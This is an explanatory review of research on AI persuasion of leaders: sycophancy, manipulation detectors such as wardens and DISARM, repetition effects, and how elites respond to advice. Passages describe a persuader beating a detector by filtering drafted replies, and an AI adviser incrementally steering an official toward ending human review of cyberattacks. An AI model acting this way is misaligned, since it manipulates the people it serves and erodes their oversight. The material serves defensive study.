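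In a three-week trial of 1,364 people by the same team, those given a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. When another 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The results may differ because people want more sympathy when discussing a personal problem than when discussing a tax bill.

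A government could instead ask its supplier for an adviser that disagrees when it should. *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy in discussions of moral questions made people more confident but made their reasoning worse, and recommends "calibrated friction". Ibrahim and Cheng's team suggest that models could present several perspectives, or ask questions before giving an opinion.

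An aide who already reads the conversations to enforce a reporting rule could also look for slanted advice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* points out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside observers could detect it. An aide who compares fifty of the adviser's replies might notice that it always leaves out the same objection, which the leader would probably miss when reading them one at a time over several months.

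## Can preparation keep up with a persuader that adapts?

An aide who notices that an AI adviser always leaves out the same objection can tell the leader to look for it. An adaptive persuader could then mention that objection and leave out a different one. Every lesson has this weakness, because its content is fixed once the leader learns it, while the persuader can change after each reply. An adviser that can read the leader's papers may even have access to the lesson.

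Nobody seems to have tested on people whether a defence still works against an AI that uses knowledge of that defence to get around it. In three experiments from 2026, programs that monitored a conversation and warned the user about manipulation as it happened worked fairly well, but the manipulator was not trying to evade them.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each model received one of eight instructions. Most were to use a particular technique, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. One was to present facts and evidence, and another was only to be as persuasive as possible.

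The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. The appeal to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Differences in the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the study. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

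The researchers did not directly control how many claims a model made, so something else about those conversations might have persuaded people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this by removing the facts. An AI argued with 1,290 Americans about a conspiracy theory each believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 after an ordinary conversation, but by only 3.8 when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Conversations half as long, with a third fewer claims, worked about as well as ordinary ones. The number of claims may therefore matter less than whether they answer the person's own reasons for believing the theory.

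Among participants who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, which is not reliably different from the 10.9-point fall. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but the warning is unlikely to have halved the AI's influence, as full disclosure did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study. Perhaps a warning does less against strong evidence. That would be welcome when the persuader is right, but not when it has picked true facts to mislead.

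Telling an AI to persuade with facts can also make it less accurate. In the 2025 study, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. None of these need look like a trick, even to a leader trained to spot tricks. Somebody would have to check the claims and look for true ones that the AI left out.

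Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their attitudes. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions after talking with an AI. In their second experiment, the instruction to use facts was the best of eight at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures, with an increase of 16.2 percentage points. The instruction that produced the most signatures, with an increase of 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the techniques as the conversation went on, including emotional appeals and requests for small commitments. It beat the best single technique by only 2.5 points. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. Technique-based training might therefore help a leader more when an AI adviser is pressing for a signature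 than when it is making a case, though nobody has tested this.

### How much does adapting help?

Part of a chatbot's advantage comes from replying. In the 2025 study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But a conversation also has room for more facts, so not all of that gain comes from adapting. When Costello and Rand's team replaced the conversation with a single message written for each person, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%.

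A persuader can also learn from conversations with thousands of other people. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations from the 2025 study to train a second model to predict how far each reply would move the listener. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

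This method can find a tactic without anyone naming it first. If the training conversations came from people who had taken a course in spotting manipulation, the system would learn what still works on them. The 2025 study used conversations with people who had no such preparation, so we don't know how much training on prepared people would improve the system.

Most evidence that fixed lessons work comes from tests against attacks that were also fixed. Refuting one argument often protects people against others, but the experiments showing this used prewritten attacks that could not be revised when they failed. The experiments on warnings had a similar limit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not tell their chatbot which disclosure each person had seen. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant that the chatbot could not begin by admitting its aim and explaining it away.

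### Warnings during the conversation

A program that reads each reply as it arrives can respond to tactics that no lesson covered. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested such a program with 488 Americans who asked an AI for advice. The AI had a hidden, harmful goal, such as steering people towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money.

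After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed users a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When a user clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative words, named the tactic, explained how it might affect the user and described the hidden motive it might serve. A summary kept count of the tactics and motives across the conversation.

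Without DISARM, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's goal. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People discussed subjects they had rated low at the start, so some of the movement in both groups may be the usual drift away from extreme answers. This makes the 12-point gap more dependable than the percentage.

But before each reply, the manipulator wrote down which tactic and motive it was about to use, and DISARM displayed that plan, so it did not have to detect anything. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all, scoring at most 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experiment therefore shows how much a very well-informed warning can help, but not whether anyone could produce that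 warning for an unknown manipulator. It also doesn't show which part of the intervention helped, since the opening notice alone might have produced much of the benefit.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) did use a separate detector. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation, and it manipulated them at ten fixed points. For example, it flattered them or described an expensive, lower-rated hotel more warmly than a better one. In one group, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when the detector found manipulation and asked the person to think again. People could dismiss the warning immediately.

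Those people followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% in the control group. Neither a version that made people write a reply to the dog (63.0%) nor two kinds of advance lesson (about 60% each) had a clear effect. With 30 people per group, though, the study can't show that live warnings beat lessons. The detector's task was also easier because it had definitions of the same five kinds of manipulation that the chatbot was told to use.

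The detector with the least inside information is the "warden", an ordinary language model that is weaker than the manipulator, reads only the conversation and privately advises the user. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested it on 120 people in *LLM Wardens*. Each person made four decisions with an AI's help, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in, and two of the four AIs were honest.

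| Live aid | What researchers measured | Without the aid | With the aid | How it found manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISARM (Smith and colleagues) | Movement towards the AI's hidden goal | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | Read the manipulator's own plan |
| AI Watchdog (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Manipulative suggestions followed | 71.7% | 53.7% | Looked for five known tactics |
| Warden (Wachowiak and colleagues) | Decisions that went the manipulator's way | 65.4% | 30.4% | Read the conversation |

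The warden's result is the most encouraging of the three for a leader, who may not know what an adviser wants. In simulations with AI models in place of users, even wardens much weaker than the manipulator gave most of the protection that equally strong wardens did. However, Wachowiak and colleagues also found that no single simulated user predicted people's behaviour well.

### False alarms and fatigue

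The warden also made people less likely to take good advice. When the AI was honest, the share of people who made the right decision fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

The warden's overall benefit depends on how often advisers are dishonest. It prevented 35 bad decisions in every 100 conversations with a manipulator, and caused about nine in every 100 with an honest AI. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is with a manipulator. If being manipulated is ten times as harmful as a mistake the warden causes, one in 40 is enough. A warden may therefore suit high-stakes decisions better than minor ones.

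AI Watchdog's detector had a similar problem. In the group that could dismiss the warnings, it caught nearly nine of the ten planned manipulations but also flagged about four of the 18 other replies. If only 20 in every 1,000 replies were manipulative, the same rates would produce about 17 correct warnings and 220 false ones.

A leader who saw that many warnings would soon stop reading them. All three experiments lasted a single session, so none measured how quickly people get used to the warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that repeated warnings become less effective, and that changing their appearance slows the decline. The warnings could also go to an aide, who would check the flagged replies and interrupt the leader only for the serious ones.

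### Getting past the detector

A persuader with a copy of the detector could test its replies before sending them. It could draft 20, discard those the detector flags, and send the most persuasive of the rest. If the detector catches 87% of manipulative replies, roughly AI Watchdog's rate, and each draft has an independent chance of escaping, at least one of the 20 would get through about 94% of the time. Real drafts resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but the persuader can try again at every turn of the conversation.

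Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a freely available model for their detector so that it could eventually run on the user's own computer, which would keep conversations private. Because the model is freely available, an attacker could also practise against an identical copy.

A detector that a persuader can evade might still reduce the harm, because the replies that escape it are likely to be milder. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, telling the chatbot to hide what it was doing cut its success from 61.2% to 40.7%, which removed more than half of what its promotion had added. The small effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* is consistent with this, although that chatbot could raise its subject, universal basic income, only when it fitted naturally into the conversation.

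### Trusting the second AI

A warden can itself influence the leader who relies on it. In the investment task, Wachowiak and colleagues found that the warden strengthened some people's wish to avoid the worst outcome and treated honest advice about the best average return as possible manipulation. AI Watchdog made people follow fewer suggestions but did not make them more aware of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call such a monitor "a second layer of persuasion" and want independent auditors to check it.

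A monitor also has to read everything the leader writes, and could learn which arguments work on them. If the adviser's supplier also runs the monitor, both may serve the same hidden aim. Even an honest monitor may do harm when it gives no warning, since the leader may take this as proof that the advice is sound. Smith and colleagues similarly worry that an interface that exposes manipulation could falsely reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to the manipulator.

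### A test against an informed persuader

An adequate test would give the persuader a full description of the defence and reward it for changing the minds of protected people. The persuader would practise on one group of them and then face a new group. A second, unprotected group would face the same persuader, to show how much the defence still helped. A third group would have the defence but talk to an honest adviser, to show how much good advice the defence made people reject.

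Such a test is feasible. If people's answers vary as much as they did in the DISARM experiment, about 1,100 people in each of two groups would be enough to detect a three-point difference. Training the persuader would take many more conversations, but researchers have already collected tens of thousands for the 2025 study. The greater difficulty is that a successful experiment would create an AI that is good at beating a defence people rely on, so the researchers would have to keep it secure.

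The closest tests of this question so far are simulations. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a setting in which an AI persuader has to work out, from conversation alone, how a simulated person resists. If the persuader repeats a strategy more than twice without progress, the simulated person becomes permanently immune to it. The researchers chose that rule, and real people may not behave that way. Guo and colleagues also used simulated readers when they tested an attacker that had been given their playbook.

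The experiment with jars of coins comes close to an adaptive test with human persuaders, because the advisers exaggerated more when their clients knew about the conflict of interest. An AI might not respond in the same way, but it would have the same reason to.

A leader's staff can make adaptation harder by keeping the details of a briefing away from any system the AI adviser can read. They can't keep the general method secret, because the research on inoculation, warnings and detectors is public, and the adviser may well have learned from it.

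## Do repeated attempts wear resistance down?

An AI adviser that fails to change a leader's mind can keep trying for years. A claim might begin to feel true because the leader has heard it so often, or the leader might get tired of arguing. Small concessions might add up to a large one. Even if none of this happens, each new attempt gives the adviser another chance to succeed.

Repeating a claim makes it familiar and therefore more believable, although most of the gain comes from the first few repetitions. This effect has the best evidence of the ways repeated attempts might wear resistance down. There is little evidence that ordinary arguing exhausts people's resistance, and in one experiment an AI became less persuasive as it went on. But researchers have hardly studied persistent AI persuaders. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), most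 experiments use simplified one-off tasks, such as rating a single message.

### Familiar claims feel truer

In a typical experiment on the "illusory truth effect", people read statements they probably can't judge from memory, such as that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days. Later they rate the truth of those statements and some new ones, and they tend to rate the repeated ones as truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

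The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Holding the opposite view doesn't prevent this effect. People who accept climate science still find climate-sceptical claims more believable after repetition, according to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested whether the illusory truth effect keeps growing with repetition. They showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, then had them rate the statements' truth a week later. In the first experiment, the 51 participants rated repeated statements 4.49 on average on a six-point scale, and new ones 3.76. Ratings rose with every increase in repetition, but roughly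 in line with the logarithm of the number of exposures. On such a curve, the first exposure adds as much as the next two together, and the twenty-first adds only about 7% as much as the first.

Repetition can also alert people to an attempt to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who repeated a claim about the benefits of microcredit up to seven times within a newspaper interview. The repetition seemed to make the claim more believable, but it also made readers think that somebody was trying to persuade them, which made them believe it less. According to the summary in *Repeated Messages*, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty found in 1979 that moderate repetition helped people see the force of an argument, while heavy repetition bored or annoyed them into finding fault with it. An AI can reword a claim and spread the repetitions over months, which might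 delay that reaction.

Believing a claim more after hearing it again is sometimes sensible. A formal model in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* shows that doing so makes people's beliefs more accurate when the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose an adviser answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the leader has no other information. If the adviser works out the answer twice from scratch and gets the same result both times, that answer is 94% likely to be right. If it only repeats its first answer, the likelihood stays at 80%, and a leader often can't tell which it has done.

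One defence is to judge a claim early. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found that repeating advertising claims had no effect when people concentrated on accuracy. Ye and colleagues suggest getting people to assess a claim when they first meet it. A leader could ask for the evidence the first time the adviser mentions a striking figure, before it becomes familiar.

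### Does resisting tire people out?

Thinking of objections takes effort, so a leader might have less energy for it after a long argument. The theory of ego depletion, which Roy Baumeister and colleagues named in 1998, implies something like this. It treats self-control as a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. To test the theory, researchers give some people a task that demands self-control, then compare their performance on a second task with everyone else's.

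Support for the theory has weakened since Martin Hagger and his colleagues pooled the published experiments and found an effect of d = 0.62. Another team corrected for bias in small studies and got a result close to zero, as Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) acknowledge in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*. Hagger then organised a new test in 23 laboratories, and Baumeister's group supported the plan. In *Developing an open science ‘mindset’*, he describes the resulting effect as trivial and indistinguishable from zero.

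Defenders of the theory argue that the test was flawed. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, argues that the 2,141 participants did a weakened version of the tiring task. In the original, people got used to crossing out every "e" in a text and then had to break the habit, but the new version left out the step that formed the habit. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports another failure to find the effect. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, dismiss a later multi-site test as uninformative.

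These replications make it unlikely that a few rounds of argument use up a leader's resistance. But they used short laboratory tasks, and none measured persuasion. We can't infer from them how well a leader would resist after sleeping four hours a night through a crisis.

### Small concessions in the prison camps

Exhaustion was one of many pressures on American prisoners in the Korean War, whose Chinese captors tried for months to change their political views. The psychologist Edgar Schein reported in *Brainwashing*, a review for a 1961 yearbook, that virtually none of the prisoners converted to communism, although many people at the time feared that the Chinese had discovered an irresistible technique of "brainwashing". Only 21 Americans chose to stay behind after the war, but between 10% and 70% of the prisoners collaborated at least once, depending on what counts as collaboration.

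The captors often started with something small. Global Dashboard describes how a prisoner would admit that America had faults, write and sign a list of them, then share the list in a discussion group or on the radio. Schein found that most of the men had collaborated at some point in ways that seemed trivial to them. A man could take each of these steps without becoming a communist, and the captors could still use the result as propaganda.

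Schein attributed much of the prisoners' compliance to isolation. The Chinese separated officers from their men, recruited informers and held back letters from home. Prisoners who couldn't safely ask a friend for advice often failed to see how a petition for "peace" might look to others. In *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein concludes that the indoctrination was not very effective but the social control was.

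Nobody can say how much the small concessions contributed on their own, because the prisoners were under other pressures too. More than 40% of them died in their first six months of captivity, and the Chinese gave extra food and medicine to those who cooperated. Albert Biderman's *Communist attempts to elicit false confessions from Air Force prisoners of war* (1957) lists eight methods that captors combined, including isolation, exhaustion, threats, occasional favours and the enforcement of trivial demands.

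The lack of converts is also weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. The lectures were crude (one speaker told the prisoners that very few Americans owned a car), and declassified Chinese documents suggest that the captors largely gave up on conversion after mid-1951. Persistent pressure did change some Western civilians in a Beijing prison, where cellmates who were themselves trying to reform urged them to confess, day and night, for weeks or months. Schein estimates that no more than about 50 Westerners went through the full process. Some came out believing they were guilty, although several changed their minds again at home.

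The gradual concessions are a better comparison for a leader than the prison, because a leader is free to go home and talk to other people. An AI adviser could work toward ending human review of cyberattacks by first suggesting that the system prepare each attack while the official reads the file. Later it could propose skipping the review for attacks that are easy to reverse, and then letting the official approve ten at a time. An aide could make the drift easier to see by comparing each proposal with the original rule instead of last month's version.

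### Attacking an inoculated belief more than once

Most inoculation experiments stage a single attack. Ivanov, Pfau and Parker (2009), in *Can inoculation withstand multiple attacks?*, added a second in a four-phase experiment with 433 people. The second attack weakened the protection somewhat, but inoculated people still resisted better than those who had received supportive messages, a message meant to restore their belief, or nothing. It made no difference whether the second attack repeated the first or used new content.

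Two of the same researchers later helped run an experiment with 230 people that included up to three attacks. Inoculated people's attitudes did not change significantly from one attack to the next. But the published statistics imply that this comparison included only about 30 people, so it could easily have missed a gradual decline. People who received two booster messages held their position better than people who received none, while a single booster had no detectable effect.

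These results give some reason to think that an inoculated belief won't collapse under a second or third challenge. But all the attacks were prewritten, and a leader who consults an AI adviser every day could face many more than three.

### Learning to distrust the persuader

Repeated attempts also give people more chances to notice that a persuader is misleading them. In an experiment reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz for money while a persuader argued for one of the two possible answers to each question. The persuader was either the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid a bonus for succeeding. The researchers randomly chose whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer.

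On the first question, people went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with the human persuaders. Claude's success rate then fell by about a point per question, while the humans' rate stayed the same. By the tenth question, Claude's lead was about four points. The success rate of a second model, DeepSeek v3, fell about as quickly.

People seem to have become more selective, which is better than distrusting everything. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, its success rate fell by 1.6 points per question. When it argued for the right one, the fall was 0.5 points and could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also looked at people who had seen through a wrong suggestion, meaning they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer. Compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% after such an experience, but seeing through a human persuader made no difference.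 This was an exploratory analysis, and people who see through one bad argument may have been harder to fool from the start.

A leader would have fewer chances to learn this way. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, often on questions where people already had a good idea of the right one. An adviser that misled a leader once in a hundred conversations would be much harder to catch, and it may take years to find out that advice about sanctions was bad. Claude also moved to a new question each time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a persuader keeps returning to the same belief.

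### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested repeated attempts to persuade people on one topic in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom-built chatbot and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

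One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert argument moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the open conversation (0.36). It changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 21 points for the open conversation.

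Most participants hardly encountered the argument, which may explain why they appeared so resistant. The researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week, but the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of these. After five weeks, only a third of participants had encountered the argument. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of participants never encountered it. Going by the published averages, the rest encountered it only three to five times in eight weeks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how rarely openings arise in ordinary use than of how well people resist persistent persuasion.

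Scarce openings only partly explain the covert argument's weak effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the argument moved the people who met it by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. But the covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, whereas someone in the covert group might have last met the argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of meeting the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice as large, though the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance.

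There was no clear sign that the effect built up. The weekly surveys showed no upward trend. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the others, but their views shifted no further. They still averaged fewer than two such conversations, so this is little evidence of what fifty would do. Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it and used it about as much as everyone else.

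A head of government who asks an adviser about cyber policy every week would give it many more chances to persuade them, because they raise the subject unprompted and expect an answer longer than 54 words. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later.

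### The arithmetic of fifty attempts

Persistence can succeed even if no attempt makes the next one any easier. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
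| 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

Suppose an adviser has a 10% chance, each time it tries, of getting a leader to abandon human review. Training that halved this chance would look impressive in an experiment with one attempt, but over 50 attempts it would lower the chance of at least one success only from 99.5% to 92%. To keep that chance under 10%, training would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.2%. Halving the chance per attempt would still delay the first success, on average from the tenth attempt to the twentieth.

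Nobody has measured the chance that persuasion makes a real leader reverse a policy. The warnings cut the average shift in people's opinions by up to half, but they may not cut that chance by the same amount.

Real attempts aren't independent either, partly because the same person hears all of them. Suppose that out of 100 leaders, 20 would give in half the time and 80 never would. The average chance on the first attempt is still 10%, but after 50 attempts the adviser has won over only those 20. Lasting differences between people therefore make the total lower than the formula suggests. De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, tested people five times over 33 days and found that some were consistently more affected by repetition than others. Growing distrust, as in the quiz experiment, would lower the total further.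 But leaders can't know in advance which group they belong to, and the illusion of invulnerability will incline them to think they're in the safer one.

A persuader that learns from each attempt is more likely to succeed eventually. If its chance of success began at 0.2% and rose by 0.2 percentage points with every attempt, it would reach 10% on the fiftieth, and the chance of at least one success in the fifty would be about 93%. Small concessions also raise this overall chance when each one makes the next easier to accept. The persuader can also wait for a good moment, such as the week after a trusted aide resigns.

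A single successful attempt matters more when its result can't be undone, as with a cyberattack. A leader persuaded to change a policy can change it back once the argument has faded from memory. For irreversible decisions, reducing the number of attempts may be easier than making every attempt almost certain to fail. The leader could agree to reopen a settled rule only on fixed dates or when an aide confirms that there is new evidence, and have the AI adviser instructed not to raise the subject otherwise. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, going from fifty attempts to ten would cut the chance that at least one succeeds from 92% to 40%. That is still a large risk, and these limits would also delay good arguments.

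## Do results from online volunteers apply to leaders and experts?

Most of the persuasion experiments tested online volunteers, and nobody seems to have published one in which an AI tries to persuade sitting politicians or chief executives. The closest evidence suggests that politicians share many of the public's biases, and that experts often follow wrong advice from an AI, though experience makes this less likely.

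Leaders differ from the volunteers in several ways that could matter. The effects in the table are mostly guesses.

| How leaders differ | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They know some subjects well | Harder to persuade on those subjects | They can notice a false claim or a missing fact |
| They are more confident | Harder to argue with, easier to flatter | They welcome advice that confirms their own judgement |
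| They have staff | Harder to persuade | Somebody else can check the claims |
| They have less time | Easier to persuade | Thinking of objections takes time |
| Their decisions have large consequences | Could go either way | They have more reason to check, but an urgent warning is harder to ignore |
| People flatter them constantly | Easier to persuade | They may have stopped noticing |
| Persuaders study them personally | Easier to persuade | A persuader can learn which arguments work on them |

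How easily leaders and experts can be misled probably depends on the subject. A finance minister who spent twenty years as an economist may be very hard to mislead about inflation but quite easy to mislead about computer security.

A defence can also be redundant for people who already know what it teaches. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand used may have been new to some volunteers, but the head of an AI company already knows that somebody can prompt a chatbot to manipulate people.

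### Politicians and the public

In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 results from 26 studies that ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. After he corrected for the number of tests, the two groups responded differently in only 19 cases, or 12%.

This evidence for generalising from volunteers to leaders may be weaker than it seems, because two groups that both ignore a message will look alike. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found that most of the experiments hardly affected anyone. Only 28 of the treatments had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 had one on elites. Where a treatment affected both groups, the effects differed significantly in 63% of cases.

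The 63% is probably too high. Elite samples tend to be small, so an effect reaches significance mainly when the estimate happens to be large, and an inflated estimate is more likely to differ from the public's. The figure also doesn't measure which group moved more. In one of the studies, Alexander Coppock and his colleagues tested persuasion directly with newspaper opinion pieces and found that they changed minds in both groups, slightly more among the public.

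Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decisions as citizens of those countries. In one, they chose between saving some people from a deadly disease for certain and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 41% of politicians chose the gamble. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, 80% did. The figures for citizens were 36% and 71%, according to the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. An AI adviser could use this effect to influence a leader without saying anything false.

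Politicians were also more likely than citizens to put another $100 million into a government loan scheme that had lost money (84% compared with 71%). Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as the sunk cost fallacy, in which people invest more because they have already lost money. But department officials in the scenario predicted that the scheme would recover both the new money and its earlier losses, so anyone who believed them had a good reason to vote yes. Politicians were no more willing to invest when the loss was larger, which also suggests that the loss wasn't their main reason. They may have trusted the department's forecast even though its last one had been wrong, which would be just as worrying in a leader with an AI adviser.

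Politicians and citizens were about equally likely to prefer whichever economic plan the researchers presented as the existing one (67% and 64%). Curtis Bram likewise found little difference in five experiments on whether people would entrench their own party's power if they had the chance.

A defence that helps the public may backfire on politicians. In a Danish experiment, 889 city councillors and a sample of the public had to work out which of two providers of elderly care, one public and one private, had more satisfied users. Councillors whose views on privatisation best fitted the correct answer had a 92% chance of finding it, compared with 57% for those whose views clashed with it most.

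Some participants knew beforehand that they would have to justify their answer to someone who disagreed. This widened the gap among councillors from 35 points to 54. It seemed to narrow the gap among the public from 51 points to 34, although the evidence for this was weaker. The gap widened only among councillors who had been in office for at least five years. Perhaps they had learned to respond to requests for reasons by defending their side.

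A leader with long practice in debate might treat a rebuttal exercise the same way. That could help the leader resist an AI that attacks their views, but it would also help an AI that flatters those views.

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) found in *The Role of Evidence in Politics* that politicians relied more on their existing attitudes when they had more information to interpret. Chatbots seem to persuade the public largely by supplying facts, so they may have less success with politicians who hold a settled view. This would not protect politicians who are deciding on an unfamiliar subject and have no settled view to rely on.

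### Experts who take advice from an AI

Doctors provide the best evidence on whether expertise protects people from bad AI advice. Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the results reported in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

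| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The ten correct suggestions resemble the months in which a leader learns to rely on an adviser. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more senior trainees were much less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but the sample is too small to estimate the size of the difference.

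Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by a language model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's answers. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%.

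If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about twice the average gap. But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. It also compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestions, so part of the gap may be the benefit the other doctors got from good advice.

The same mixture of benefit and harm appears in real clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient records from 16 clinics in Kenya. The AI made a harmful recommendation in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 other cases, a risk in the clinician's first draft was gone from the final version. By this count, listening to the AI helped the clinicians more often than it hurt them, though the count doesn't reflect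 how serious each risk was.

Some experts seem to take little notice of AI. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who hadn't. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to distrust and override algorithms. Perhaps experts start out sceptical and stop checking after the advice has been right several times. The radiologists' behaviour fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

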